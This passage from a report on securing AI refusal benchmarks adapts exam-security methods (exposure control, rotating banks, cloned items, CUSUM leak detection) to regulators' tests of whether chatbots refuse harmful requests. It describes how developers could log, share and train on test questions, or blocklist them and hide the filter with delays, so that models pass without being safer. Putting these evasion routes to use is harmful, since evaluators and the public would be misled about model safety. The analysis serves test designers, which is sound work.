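3. Simulate the test again with these values. When the program skips an item it takes the next best one, so other items now have a higher P(S) and may need new values.
4. Repeat until the highest exposure rates settle near the ceiling.

Suppose the ceiling is 20% and the program selects an item in 80% of simulated sittings. P(A|S) is then 0.25. In the live test, the program draws a random number between 0 and 1 each time it selects the item. If the number is 0.25 or less, the candidate gets the item. If not, the program drops the item for that candidate and tries the next best item.

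The ceiling is only approximate, because an item set to appear in 20% of sittings will often appear in slightly more by chance. In Huebner's simulations, between 15% and 30% of the bank exceeded the ceiling, though on average by only about one percentage point. A bigger drawback is that the values apply only to one bank and one population of candidates. If the tester removes a leaked item, the program selects other items more often, and the tester has to repeat the simulations.

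Some testers add randomness to the choice of items. Under the "5-4-3-2-1" method, the program picks the first item at random from the five most informative, the second from the top four, and so on. From the fifth item onwards, it always picks the most informative. The "randomesque" method picks at random from the same number of top items throughout the test. Georgiadou and colleagues cite studies in which choosing among six items worked well, while choosing among three did not spread exposure enough.

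An item can also stay under an overall ceiling while being used heavily within one group. An item that appears in only 10% of sittings may go to almost every strong candidate. Lewis and Stocking (1995), in *A New Method of Controlling Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, therefore control the rate separately at each level of ability. On a refusal test, this would stop the strictest models from all getting the same few difficult items.

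Chen and colleagues reproduce results from a 1998 simulation of several of these methods. The simulation used 30-item tests and a 10% ceiling for Sympson–Hetter. The last row below follows from the size of the bank alone.

| Method | Highest exposure rate, bank of 360 | Average overlap between two tests, bank of 360 | Average overlap, bank of 720 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 100% | 37% | 34% |
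| 5-4-3-2-1 | 72% | 36% | 34% |
| Sympson–Hetter | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| Separate limits by ability | 10% | 9% | 6% |
| Purely random choice | about 8% | 8% | 4% |

van der Linden and Veldkamp (2002), in *Constraining Item Exposure in Computerized Adaptive Testing with Shadow Tests*, found a way to avoid the preliminary simulations. Before each sitting, the program decides at random which items are eligible for that candidate, and it removes the rest from the bank for the whole sitting. After the sitting, it updates each item's probability of being eligible, P(E), using the exposure rate so far. Leaving aside the rare cases in which the remaining items can't make up a valid test, the rule is

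new P(E) = min(1, r · P(E)/P(A)).

For example, if the ceiling is 20% and an item with a P(E) of 0.30 has appeared in 25% of sittings, its P(E) drops to 0.24. If the item has appeared in only 10%, its P(E) rises to 0.60. The tester can remove a leaked item at any time, and the other items' probabilities adjust automatically.

Van der Linden and Veldkamp simulated a 50-item adaptive version of the Law School Admission Test with an exposure ceiling of 25%. Without any control, 38 items or shared reading passages exceeded the ceiling, with an average exposure rate of 70%. With the new method, none exceeded it by more than one percentage point. The rates were stable after 1,000 candidates, a number that a university admission test reaches quickly. At the 2025 pace of 446 completed filings a year, China's regulator would need more than two years to test 1,000 services once each. Van der Linden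 and Choi have since made the method respond faster (*Improving Item-Exposure Control in Adaptive Testing*, 2020).

These controls usually reduce precision only slightly. Van der Linden and Veldkamp found a negligible effect on the accuracy of the ability estimates. In one of Huebner's pass/fail simulations, lowering the Sympson–Hetter ceiling from 25% to 15% reduced correct decisions from 89% to 88% and lengthened the average test from 47.0 to 48.3 items. *Comparison of methods for controlling maximum exposure rates in computerized adaptive testing* (2009) reports that the precision of Sympson–Hetter, the eligibility method and a strict cutoff differed only in the third decimal place. Setting separate limits by ability reduces precision more. Georgiadou and colleagues describe one comparison in which such limits gave the lowest overlap but lost some precision, especially for very weak and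 very strong candidates. Models that refuse nearly everything they should are at the strong end of the scale, so a refusal test with these limits could lose precision where the regulator needs it.

### How much two forms overlap

A candidate who remembers a whole test can help the next one only with the items that both tests contain. Chen and colleagues derived the average overlap from the exposure rates. Let N be the size of the bank, L the length of a form and r the exposure rate of an item. The probability that two sittings both include the item is about r², so the expected number of shared items is the sum of r² over the bank. The rates themselves add up to L, because every sitting uses L items, and their average is therefore L/N. Rewriting the sum of squares in terms of the average and the variance, then dividing by L, gives the share of a form that overlaps:

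average overlap = (N/L) · Var(r) + L/N.

If all items appear equally often, the variance is zero and the overlap is L/N, the lowest possible value. Exposure controls reduce the variance but cannot lower L/N. In the simulated mathematics test with 20 items from a bank of 360, the variance without controls was 0.0138, which gives an overlap of 18 × 0.0138 + 0.056, or about 30%. Sympson–Hetter combined with balanced content reduced the variance to 0.0023 and the overlap to just under 10%. Doubling the bank hardly helped when there was no exposure control, because the program kept choosing the same items and the variance term remained large.

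A refusal test that draws its questions at random already has the lowest possible average overlap between forms for its bank. Suppose a regulator has its own bank of 500 should-refuse items and draws 300 for each sitting, the minimum sizes that the Chinese standard sets for providers' banks. Each item then has an exposure rate of 60%, and two forms share 180 items on average. Sympson–Hetter and its successors can't reduce this overlap, because any form of 300 uses 60% of the bank.

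The developer soon sees almost every item in the bank. Each sitting shows it 60% of the items it hasn't yet seen, so 200 remain unseen after one sitting, 80 after two and 32 after three. When a developer sits the test for the third time, it has already seen 84% of the items on the form, on average. If it has trained its model to refuse all of those, the model needs to refuse only about 69% of the new items for an expected score of 95%.

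With a bank of 5,000, two forms of 300 share only 18 items on average. After three sittings the developer has seen about 850 items in the bank, and so about 17% of the items on its next form. The regulator could also shorten the form, but that would make the score less precise. Cutting the form from 300 items to 150 raises the standard error from 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points at a refusal rate of 95%.

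### Why a ceiling protects little against developers

Exposure ceilings work for human candidates largely because people forget. Kaplan's list had about 11 different questions for each of the 18 employees who had seen the second pool. A developer with logs, however, keeps all 300 should-refuse questions from a single sitting, along with the should-answer questions.

Developers can also use far more questions than a person can. In a 1994 proposal, preserved in Elon University's collection of predictions, the test-preparation executive John Katzman suggested that testing companies build banks of 10,000 items, including old published ones, so that students could not memorise and share enough answers to matter. A student might not be able to memorise a bank of that size, but Schaeffer and colleagues trained small models that memorised a test of 5,000 problems. A large bank of refusal questions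 helps only while developers have not seen most of it.

A ceiling also limits the wrong quantity, the share of all sittings in which an item appears, regardless of who takes them. If an item appears in 3 of 446 sittings, its exposure rate is below 1%, but all three sittings could belong to the same developer. Even a low rate can let many developers see an item. With 300 items drawn from 5,000, each item appears in 6% of sittings, or about 27 out of 446. Most of 27 human examinees would soon forget a question, but up to 27 companies could keep it permanently.

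### Recording what each developer has seen

A more useful control is a ledger of every item shown to each developer. The regulator can exclude those items from the developer's later forms, so that no two forms given to the same developer overlap. Van der Linden and Veldkamp's program already assembles a complete test that meets all the content rules while excluding items that are ineligible for the candidate. A regulator could use the same program but determine which items are ineligible from the ledger instead of by a random draw. For fixed forms prepared in advance, *Controlling Test Overlap Rate in Automated Assembly of Multiple Equivalent Test Forms* (Lin, 2010) applies overlap controls when building the forms.

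The ledger makes the most difference for developers who take the test many times, so it matters in a system where companies that fail can adjust their models and try again. Suppose a bank holds 5,000 questions, and a model refuses 90% of new questions and every question its developer has seen. Without a ledger, the developer has seen an average of 6% of the questions on its second form, which raises the model's expected score by 0.6 percentage points. By the tenth form, it has seen 43% of the questions, and the gain is 4.3 points. With the ledger, the gain from repeated questions is zero each time.

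Separate forms use up a bank quickly. After the first sitting with a 300-item form, a bank of 500 has only 200 unseen items left, too few for a second form. A bank of 5,000 provides 16 separate forms, but only if it has enough items on each risk. If a risk has the Chinese minimum of 20 items and a form uses 12 of them, only 8 remain for the next form. Sixteen forms with 12 items per risk would need at least 192 items on each of the 17 risks. The regulator can write replacements, but it has to do so before the risk with the fewest items runs out.

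The ledger must also list every company that could have logged the questions. If a start-up's chatbot runs on another company's model and servers, that may include both companies. A developer's record should carry over when it renames a service or sets up a subsidiary. The regulator should also group near-paraphrases and treat the whole group as seen once the developer has seen any one of them.

### When developers share items

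A ledger for each developer does not help if developers exchange questions. The Hangzhou company that asked its peers after failing an audit shows that they sometimes do, and a coaching agency could collect questions from all its clients. If k sittings contribute complete forms of 300 items drawn independently from a bank of N, the share of the bank that the group knows is

1 − (1 − 300/N)^k.

| Sittings in the shared collection | Bank of 500 | Bank of 5,000 | Bank of 50,000 |
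|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 6% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 94% | 17% | 1.8% |
| 10 | more than 99.9% | 46% | 6% |
| 50 | more than 99.9% | 95% | 26% |

The group doesn't have to be large. If 22 of the 446 services that completed filing in 2025, about 5%, had contributed their forms, their collection would have covered 74% of a bank of 5,000 questions. If a newcomer had access to that collection and its model refused only 80% of new questions, its expected score would be almost 95%, even though the regulator's ledger would have no record of the newcomer seeing any of the questions.

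The regulator could treat developers that share questions as one developer and keep a joint ledger for them. It would first have to find out which ones share, and they have an incentive not to say. It is safer to assume that any question sent to one developer's servers may reach all the others. A question would then stay secret only until its first use, unless the regulator can test the model somewhere the developer can't record the questions.

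### Using each item only once

The strictest rule allows each item to appear on only one form. Writing a new form for every sitting would be very expensive. With 300 should-refuse and 300 should-answer items per sitting, 446 sittings a year would take 267,600 items. But developers that take the test at the same time can share a form, since none of them can pass the questions on before the others start. If the regulator held one test date a month, it would need only 7,200 items a year.

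ETS planned something similar for the GRE after questions appeared on websites in Asia. The Cornell Daily Sun's *GRE Takes On New Test Format in Oct. 2006* (2005) describes a test with 29 dates a year and a separate set of questions for each. The Harvard Crimson's *GRE Revisions Scrapped* reports that ETS dropped the plan after four years and $12 million because it could not secure enough seats and test centres for all the candidates.

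A regulator could test a month's worth of AI services in one afternoon, since models do not need seats in an exam room. China completed about 50 filings a month in the first ten months of 2026, so the regulator would send the same 600 questions to 50 services. People would have to judge 30,000 answers, the same number as if the tests were spread over the month, and they could do it after the test had closed.

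Fixed dates would delay some launches, because a developer that failed a test or missed its date would have to wait for the next one. The test would also have to be short, because a developer could otherwise log the first questions as they arrived and adjust its filters before the rest, or warn a competitor whose test had not yet started. Because successive tests would have no questions in common, the regulator would need some other way to check that one month's questions were as hard as the last month's.

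In return, the regulator could give developers the questions after each test date. Developers could then train their models on the questions the models got wrong, as the Chinese standard encourages, without learning any question on the next form.

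## Rotating, retiring and replacing questions

A regulator that tests every developer on fixed dates can use each question once and then publish it. Examination bodies that test all year round reuse their questions. They divide the bank, change which part is in use, take questions out of use for a while and replace some of them.

### Dividing a bank into parallel parts

The parts, called sub-banks here, must be parallel: each needs the same mix of subjects and difficulty, or a candidate's result would depend on which one was in use. Ariel, Veldkamp and van der Linden (2002), in *Constructing Rotating Item Pools for Constrained Adaptive Testing*, build them in two stages:

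1. Sort the items into small sets of near-twins, with as many items in each set as there will be sub-banks. The distance between items i and j is |aᵢ − aⱼ| + w|bᵢ − bⱼ|, where a is discrimination, b is difficulty and w adjusts for their different scales. A program looks for the sets with the smallest total distance.
2. Give each sub-bank one item from every set, so that all the sub-banks provide nearly the same total information at several levels of ability. Further constraints balance the types of item and the amount of reading.

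They tried this on 2,131 items from the Law School Admission Test, split into four sub-banks, with 1,000 simulated candidates taking a 24-item adaptive test. When the program chose from the whole bank, at least one item went to every candidate. With four sub-banks, no item went to more than 30% of candidates. Most of that improvement comes from splitting up the candidates, since everyone on a given sub-bank still gets the same first item, but only about a quarter of candidates are on that sub-bank. Ability estimates became slightly less accurate, which a few more items per test would correct. Assigning the near-twins at random worked about as well as optimising the second stage.

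Dividing the bank did little to increase the use of neglected items, and more than 1,500 of the 2,131 items never appeared. Ariel and colleagues made item use more even by letting sub-banks overlap, with popular items in only one and unpopular items in all of them, but errors were slightly larger.

A regulator could do the same by hand for a refusal test. For each risk, it would rank the items by difficulty, put one of the four easiest in each of four sub-banks, then do the same with the next four, and so on. To check the result, it could follow Wang et al. (2022), who in *Evaluation of Comparability of Scores and Passing Decisions* compared the four pools of each of two tests partly by the passing rate at each level of ability. A model of a given ability should have the same chance of passing whichever sub-bank it gets.

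### What happens when a group collects the items

Refusal tests that draw items at random already use the whole bank evenly, so the only reason to divide it into pools is to contain leaks. In *The Effectiveness of Enhancing Test Security by Using Multiple Item Pools*, Zhang and Chang (2005) studied random selection when candidates share items on a large scale. They found that several pools worked better than one only under certain conditions.

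Suppose a regulator has 5,000 should-refuse questions and draws forms of 300, and a coaching agency has collected one complete form. If the bank is undivided, the agency will already have, on average, 6% of the questions on its next client's form. If the regulator has split the bank into ten sub-banks of 500 and picks one at random for each sitting, there is a one in ten chance that the agency has 60% of the questions, and otherwise it has none. A model that refuses all the collected questions and 90% of new ones has under a 1% chance of reaching a 95% pass mark when the agency has 6% of the form, but about an 86% chance when it has 60%. Splitting the bank therefore raises the client's chance of passing from under 1% to about 9%, even though the average overlap is still 6%.

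Sub-banks work better when the regulator uses them one after another and never reuses one. Any items the agency collected in January are then useless in February. Within January, though, items leak faster than they would from a large bank, because a single sitting reveals 60% of a 500-item sub-bank.

*Severity of Organized Item Theft in Computerized Adaptive Testing* (Yi, Zhang and Chang, 2006) found that organised theft could do very severe damage, especially when the thieves took the test early in the life of an item pool, which makes sense because everyone who takes the test later can use what they stole. Of the three adaptive methods it compared, choosing the most informative item with Sympson–Hetter exposure control was the most vulnerable.

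*Summary of Literature Review of Item Exposure, Test Security, and Forensics* (Waugh, Walion and colleagues, 2019), a review for the US Air Force, cites work by Guo, Tay and Drasgow which found that adaptive tests, and tests that a computer assembles separately for each candidate, resist cheating better than paper tests. Most refusal tests that draw random forms are of the second kind, so they already have this advantage.

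*Conspiracy Theory*, a study of cheating in continuous testing, reports a simulation in which a small group of conspirators could significantly inflate the scores of weaker candidates. Similarly, a model that refuses few new questions gains the most when a refusal test uses known ones, because it would otherwise have failed more of them.

### Why resting works for people and not for developers

Waugh and colleagues also describe giving items periodic "vacations" from live forms and reshuffling the bank unpredictably, so that candidates would have to memorise far more items to gain an advantage.

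Resting a question works on human candidates because, by the time it returns, most of those who saw it have passed and moved on, and the others have forgotten much of it. Even with people, resting protects a question only partly. Air Force candidates can take the same promotion test four to seven times. Sommer and Arendasy (2025) write in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* that the score gains from retaking a test shrink with time but remain notable after several years.

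Neither reason applies to AI developers. The same companies come back with each new model, and their stored logs preserve the questions. A new model is a new candidate only in a formal sense, because its developer can train it on everything collected for the old one. Models do forget to some extent. In the experiment by Schaeffer and colleagues, further training on fresh text weakened the memorised answers. That might help with items a model was trained on by accident, but not when the developer still has the items and can train on them again.

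Rested items should therefore count as used, but they are still worth keeping. Answering a dangerous request that the developer has had on file for a year is a clear sign of a problem with the model, though refusing it is only weak evidence of safety. A regulator could use old items as an easy way to catch models that have become worse, and leave them out of the official refusal rate.

### How much a monthly update renews

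If a tester replaces a random share f of the bank each month, the share of today's items still in use after m months is

(1 − f)^m.

| Replaced each month | Left after 3 months | Left after 6 months | Left after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 items in 500 | 98% | 96% | 93% |
| 5% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 73% | 53% | 28% |
| 25% | 42% | 18% | 3% |
| 50% | 13% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Any row of this table would satisfy the Chinese standard's duty to update monthly, so that duty guarantees very little.

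Replacing 10% of the bank each month removes all the original questions in ten months if the oldest are replaced first, but leaves 35% of them if the questions are chosen at random.

The table is also too optimistic, because it assumes that the developer looked only once. Suppose a developer takes one test a month and each form shows it a share s of the bank. If it knows a share K of the bank before a sitting, it knows K + s(1 − K) afterwards, and 1 − f of that survives the monthly replacement. In the long run K settles at

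K = (1 − f)s / (1 − (1 − f)(1 − s)).

A form of 300 questions drawn from a bank of 500 uses 60% of the bank (s = 0.6). If 10% of the bank is replaced each month, the developer already knows 84% of each new form (K = 84%). A model that refuses every question the developer has seen, but only 68% of the others, can then expect to score 95%. Replacing half the bank each month lowers K to 38%. Enlarging the bank to 5,000 questions while still replacing 10% a month lowers it to 35%.

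A ledger would prevent these repeats for a single developer, but not for a group of developers that pools its logs and sees nearly the whole bank every month. For such a group, s is close to 1 and K is close to 1 − f, so if 10% of the bank is renewed each month, the group has already seen about 90% of the questions, whatever the bank's size.

### Replacing items when measurements call for it

A fixed schedule does not account for how items perform. In April 2026, MLCommons described a system for AILuminate that does, the Continuous Prompt Stewardship System, and said it was building the first parts that year. MLCommons calls an item's question a "prompt."

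Under this scheme, MLCommons uses statistics on each prompt to decide when to retire it. It may retire a prompt that no longer separates safer models from less safe ones (a fall in discrimination) or that nearly every model handles well (a ceiling effect). It also watches for prompts whose results have started to move together, since the second of two such prompts adds little to the first. It replaces retired prompts with ones from a private reserve.

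After each change, the system recalculates how well the set covers its 12 hazard categories, the range of difficulty and the variety of language. If a category has too few questions, writers are instructed to add more in the next round. Without this step, a bank could gradually lose a whole subject. If models improved fastest on questions about terrorism, for example, those questions would reach the ceiling first, and a rule applied to each question separately would remove most of them.

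MLCommons is also widening the group of people who write prompts. Contracted suppliers wrote the first set. Future writers will include staff, hired specialists, volunteers from member organisations and members of the public whose identity MLCommons has checked. More writers should make the prompts more varied, but any of them could leak prompts. Examination bodies require their writers to sign confidentiality agreements, to have no conflict of interest and, as Waugh and colleagues report, not to take the exam for 18 months. An AI company can hardly promise to keep its models from taking the test for that long. But MLCommons plans to record who wrote each prompt, when, by what method and why. A tester could then exclude prompts written by a developer's employees from the version of the test used on that developer's models.

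The scheme relies on AI companies agreeing to let the test prompts through, because thousands of harmful requests would otherwise trigger the companies' defences against abuse. Such an agreement does not by itself ensure that the companies delete the prompts afterwards.

### Calendar or measurement

The case for measuring whether a question still works, instead of retiring it on a fixed date, is stronger when the candidates are human. Zara (2006) points out in *Defining Item Compromise* that hundreds of thousands of candidates could see an item without compromising it, so the number of exposures is a poor guide to whether it still works, and retiring it on schedule would waste a good question. But a single exposure can be enough to compromise a question when an AI developer keeps logs.

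Measurement is also slow when few models take the test. If each form draws 300 items from a bank of 5,000, each item appears in about 27 of 446 sittings a year. Suppose a leak raises an item's refusal rate from 80% to 95%. With 27 answers before the leak and 27 after it, the rise is 1.7 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. After using the leaked item for a year, the regulator still would not be sure. Statistics that combine many items do better, but they also need time.

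The retirement rule doesn't distinguish between two possible causes of a ceiling effect, where nearly every model refuses an item. Developers may have trained on the item, or models in general may have become safer. In the first case, the regulator should replace the item and ask who leaked it. In the second, it may want to keep a few such items for each risk. Retiring these items also makes the bank harder on average, so an unchanged model will score lower and could fail unless the tester adjusts the pass mark.

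A sensible rule would have the regulator set a maximum life for every item, in sittings or months, and retire items sooner if measurements show they have stopped being useful. The maximum is needed because some leaks can't be seen in the data. If developers can log and share the questions, it has to be very short, perhaps a single test date.

### How long AI tests stay useful

MLCommons supports its case for constant renewal with scores from BenchRisk, a rating of AI tests that McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*. BenchRisk scores 26 tests from 0 to 100 on five qualities, including longevity, the ability to keep giving reliable results over time. The median longevity score is about 5, and six tests score zero. AILuminate has the highest score, 75, followed by the private version of the puzzle test ARC-AGI at 52, and no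 other test scores above 28.

The figures come from a checklist by McGregor and colleagues of 57 ways a test can mislead its users and 196 precautions against them. Each failure has a severity between 0 and 1, set by expert judgement, and a likelihood that starts at 1. Its risk is severity times likelihood. Precautions lower one or both, and the test earns points equal to the reduction in risk. For example, letting developers run a test as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. AILuminate restricts testing on demand, which lowers the likelihood by 0.7, to 0.3. The risk falls from 0.8 to 0.24, so AILuminate earns 0.56 points. WinoGrande, a public test of common-sense reasoning, earns none for this failure.

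A longevity score of 75 therefore means that a test has adopted many of the listed precautions, not that anyone has observed it lasting longer. McGregor and colleagues compared longevity scores with how quickly models improved on seven of the tests, but they say the sample is far too small for conclusions. The judgements are also somewhat subjective. When five co-authors separately scored one test, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 precautions.

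AILuminate also had an advantage. BenchRisk grew out of work at MLCommons and shares at least one author with AILuminate. McGregor and colleagues developed BenchRisk first on an early version of AILuminate and then on AILuminate itself. They disclose these ties and accept that the order of work probably biased the scores, mostly in favour of the tests they examined first. But the gap between 75 and 5 is too wide for this bias to explain all of it. Most of the 26 tests come from academics who published their questions so that others could repeat the work, and a published test scores badly on a list that gives points for keeping questions secret.

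Keeping questions secret isn't enough either. ARC-AGI's private set stayed private, but competitors made about 10,000 scored attempts at it over four years, and its creators suspect that these attempts let competitors fit their solutions to the test.

### Where new items come from

Traditionally, experts write each item. As Sommer and Arendasy describe the process, specialists define what the item should measure and draft it, an independent panel checks it for accuracy and fairness, the writers revise it, and the examination body tries it on real candidates to estimate its difficulty. Each item goes through these steps separately, so the work per item hardly falls as more are written. Trying a refusal item on a developer's model exposes the item to the developer, so the tester has to use models it runs itself.

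Templates are a faster way to produce new questions. A writer marks the parts of a good question that can change and lists alternatives for each, and a program generates variants, known as clones. A template for a request the AI should refuse might ask for a leaflet stirring up hatred against a group in a town, with the group and town filled in from lists. Test designers call features that affect difficulty "radicals" and those that don't "incidentals". If only incidentals change, the clones should be equally hard.

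Variants of the same question often differ in difficulty. For *Automated Item Generation* (2023), Westacott, Badger and colleagues made four variants of each of 50 medical questions and gave one variant of each question to each of four groups of final-year students, 2,218 in all. In 21 of the 46 sets of variants that survived review, the share of correct answers differed by at least 0.15 between variants. For one question about kidney stones, the share ranged from 0.30 to 0.60, probably because only some variants put the patient's pain in its textbook location. Each medical school took only one of the four papers, so some of the variation may reflect differences between schools. Expert judges rated the variants as much closer in difficulty than they turned out to be, so reviewers may not notice which details make a question harder or easier.

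Visual puzzles show a similar pattern. *An item response theory analysis of the matrix reasoning item bank (MaRs-IB)* found that changing only the type of wrong answers offered lowered accuracy by about 20%. Three known design features together explained about half of the variation in difficulty between clones.

Glas and van der Linden proposed a model that allows for such variation, and *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* describes it along with later extensions. In a simple version, clone j of family i has difficulty

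bᵢⱼ = μᵢ + εᵢⱼ,

where μᵢ is the family's average difficulty and εᵢⱼ is a random deviation with standard deviation σᵢ. The tester estimates μ and σ from a few clones, and can then use new ones without trying each of them out first. Suppose that a = 1, σ = 1 and a model's level is 2 points above the family average. It refuses the average clone 88% of the time, a clone one standard deviation harder 73% of the time, and one that much easier 95% of the time. For a single item that is a large spread. But if a form takes one clone from each of 300 such families, most of the differences cancel out, and the model's expected score varies from form to form with a standard deviation of only about 0.7 percentage points.

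For refusal items, σ could be large. Golchin and Wetter's rewording of *AdvBench* showed that wording an examination body would treat as incidental can be the most important radical on a refusal test. Swapping one town for another is probably safe, but changing the ethnic group may not be if developers trained their models more heavily on some groups than on others.

### When one clone gives away the rest

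Cloning produces many items with little effort, but the extra items only help if a developer that has seen one clone gains little on the others. Human candidates do gain from having seen similar items. In the meta-analyses that Sommer and Arendasy review, people who retake an identical test improve by 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.22 to 0.23 on an alternate form. But when the alternate form differs from the first only in surface features, the gain is often almost as large as on the identical test, probably because candidates learn how to solve a type of problem and can use the same method on every clone.

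By contrast, the small language models that Schaeffer and colleagues trained gained nothing on altered versions of the problems they had memorised. This suggests that clones would be nearly as good as new items.

That result probably doesn't carry over to refusals. A clone of a mathematics problem has a new answer that the model must work out, but the right response to a clone of a should-refuse item is the same refusal. A model that has learned to refuse to write the leaflet about one town will probably refuse to write it about another. A determined developer can also use a language model to generate several hundred variants of a logged question and train on all of them. This takes very little time or money, and the regulator then gains nothing from its template.

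An experiment could show whether clones of a question work as separate test items. The tester would take an open model, train it to refuse one clone from each of 100 families, and then test it on other clones from those families and on clones from 100 families it had never seen. If refusals rise about equally in both groups, the model has learned to refuse more generally. If they rise much more in the trained families, training on one clone prepares the model for the others. In that case, four clones of one question should count as one item, both in the ledger and in estimates of how long the bank will last.

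Clones are still useful when several forms go out on the same test date. Each developer can get different wording at similar difficulty, which makes it harder for one developer to warn another during the test.

### Items written by language models

Language models can write questions without a template, and examination bodies already use AI to clone questions under supervision. The 2026 study *Generation of Kazakhstan's unified national testing variants using AI* took 120 mathematics questions from the national test and varied the numbers, setting and wording while keeping each question's logic.

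A regulator that uses a model to write refusal test questions needs to run it on its own machines. If the regulator uses a commercial model on the developer's servers, that developer receives every question before the test begins, including those held in reserve. The regulator also needs a model that will write harmful requests, since a well-trained chatbot may refuse or write only mild ones.

McGregor and colleagues note that items written by a model may also raise or lower the scores of particular models, and that the effect can't be known without an experiment. They suggest comparing the model that helped write the items with models that didn't, and dropping the generated items if the model that helped has an unfair advantage. For instance, a model might easily recognise that a request is harmful if it is the kind the model would write itself.

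It can be hard to tell afterwards which items a model wrote. MLCommons describes the 24,000 prompts in the first version of AILuminate as "human-authored", but McGregor and colleagues list AILuminate among the tests that deliberately use language models to produce data. MLCommons plans to keep a record of authorship, which should prevent such disagreements about future prompts.

### What a year of new items costs

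No published price exists for a refusal item, so the nearest guide is the cost of exam questions. Westacott and colleagues cite Rudner's estimate of $1,500 to $2,500 each. A refusal item may well cost less because it doesn't need plausible wrong answers. The table applies Rudner's range to three ways of supplying a monthly test with 300 should-refuse items. The last column assumes that 50 services take the test each month and that a developer can see all their logs.

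| Plan | New items a year | Yearly cost | Share of the next form already known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of 500, replace 10% a month | 600 | $0.9–1.5 million | 90% |
| Bank of 5,000, replace 10% a month | 6,000 | $9–15 million | 90% |
| New form every month | 3,600 | $5.4–9 million | 0% |

The large bank is the worst choice here. It costs $7.5–12.5 million to build and then needs two thirds more writing each year than a completely new form every month would. It protects no better against pooled logs than the small bank does. Its advantage is that developers can take the test on any day.

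Adding 300 new should-answer items a month doubles the cost of the third plan to between $10.8 million and $18 million a year, or $18,000 to $30,000 for each of 600 services. If refusal items cost $100 apiece, the whole programme would cost $720,000 a year, or $1,200 per service.

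## Detecting leaked questions and developers who know them

Testers who reuse questions can look for leaks in two ways, and examination bodies use both. They can follow one question across many test takers and watch for a rise in success, which shows whether the question needs replacing. They can also compare one test taker's results on old questions with its results on questions it can't have seen, which shows whether to trust that test taker's score.

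### Comparing recent answers with earlier ones

When an exam question leaks, more candidates answer it correctly. Jinming Zhang's *A Sequential Procedure for Detecting Compromised Items in the Item Pool* (2014) uses this fact in a moving-window test. After each new answer to a question, the test compares the share of correct answers among the most recent ones, say the last 50, with the share among all earlier answers.

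An adaptive exam can detect leaks by tracking the share of correct answers on each item over time. Liu, Han and Li (2019) explain in *Compromised Item Detection for Computerized Adaptive Testing* that such an exam gives each item mostly to candidates near the item's level, so the share correct stays about the same if the item hasn't leaked. A refusal test that draws items at random doesn't match items to models this way. If this year's models are safer than last year's, refusals rise on every should-refuse item, and the program would report leaks throughout the bank.

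Zhang and Li dealt with part of this problem in *Monitoring Items in Real Time to Enhance CAT Security* (2016) by comparing the window with a prediction instead of with earlier answers. Cao (2017), in *A Power Study of a Compromised Item Detection Procedure*, a thesis that Zhang supervised, gives the formula:

z = (X − ΣPⱼ) / √(ΣPⱼ(1 − Pⱼ)).

X is the number of correct answers in the window, and Pⱼ is the probability that candidate j would answer correctly without having seen the item, under item response theory. If each of 50 candidates has a 60% chance of answering correctly, the expected number is 30 and the standard deviation is 3.46. With 38 correct answers, z is 2.3.

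A value of 2.3 would be good evidence of a leak in a single test, but the program repeats the test after every answer. Three independent tests at the 5% level already have a 14% chance of at least one false alarm, and a hundred have a more than 99% chance. Testers therefore simulate an exam without leaks to find a cutoff that keeps the overall false-alarm rate low. Cao did this with 400 items and 5,000 simulated candidates. The procedure detected nearly every leaked item, even when the candidates' ability rose steadily or went up and down over time.

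Liu and colleagues got far worse results from Zhang's 2014 procedure. It flagged more than 70% of the sound items in every scenario they simulated, despite a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. Repeated testing with an uncorrected cutoff would produce errors of about that size, so the cutoff may have caused them rather than the method itself.

### Adding up small differences

A slow leak may never make a single window look unusual. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954 and factories use to monitor quality, adds up small differences until they become large:

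Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + observedₜ − expectedₜ − k).

C starts at zero. Subtracting the allowance k each time stops ordinary chance variation from building up in C, and the tester investigates the item once C rises above a limit, h. Suppose ten models a month receive a should-refuse item, seven of them are expected to refuse it, k = 0.5 and h = 4.

| Month | Refusals out of 10 | Observed − expected − k | C |
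|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 9 | +1.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 9 | +1.5 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 9 | +1.5 | 5.0 (alarm) |

Nine refusals in one month mean little, since a sound item gets nine or more about 15% of the time. Three such months in a row push C over the limit. With these settings, a sound item sets off a false alarm about once every 60 months, so a bank of 500 items would produce about eight false alarms a month. A higher h would reduce false alarms but delay real ones.

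*Monitoring Item Performance With CUSUM Statistics in Continuous Testing* (Lee and Lewis, 2021) adapted the method to exams in which each sitting brings only a few answers to an item. In simulations and calculations, it detected leaks quickly with groups of at least ten candidates, and errors in estimating candidates' ability did little harm.

A regulator can find ten models to test, but not enough for ten to answer every item each month. An item in a bank of 5,000 would get roughly 27 answers a year, so collecting a group of ten answers would take more than four months, and collecting the four groups that triggered the alarm in the table would take about a year and a half.

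### Response times

Candidates who already know a question tend to answer it faster. Choe, Zhang and Chang (2017), in *Sequential Detection of Compromised Items Using Response Times in Computerized Adaptive Testing*, monitored the share of correct answers and the average response time for each item. In simulations with a real item pool, this caught markedly more leaked items than monitoring answers alone, with fewer false alarms. *A Statistical Test for the Detection of Item Compromise* also uses both measures. In its examples, ten candidates who already knew a leaked item were enough to detect the leak almost every time if the item was difficult and discriminating, while easier items needed about 20.

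Response time is a poor sign that a developer has seen a question, because it depends mainly on the hardware, the load on the servers and the length of the reply. A short refusal arrives sooner than a long answer whether or not the developer has seen the question. For models that write out their reasoning before replying, the length of that reasoning might be a better sign, since a model trained to refuse a particular question may do so after little reasoning. But a developer could train the model to reason at length before refusing.

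Timing is more useful for detecting a filter. If a developer puts known test questions on a blocklist, the refusal may come back before the model has had time to produce a word. Ordinary keyword filters are just as fast, though, so the regulator would have to reword the questions and see whether the fast refusals stop. Timing no longer reveals the filter if the developer adds a delay.

### How long detection takes

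Knowledge of a question may spread gradually. Liu and colleagues therefore fit a curve to the share of wrong answers each day:

πₜ = π₀(1 − exp(−exp(βt + α))).

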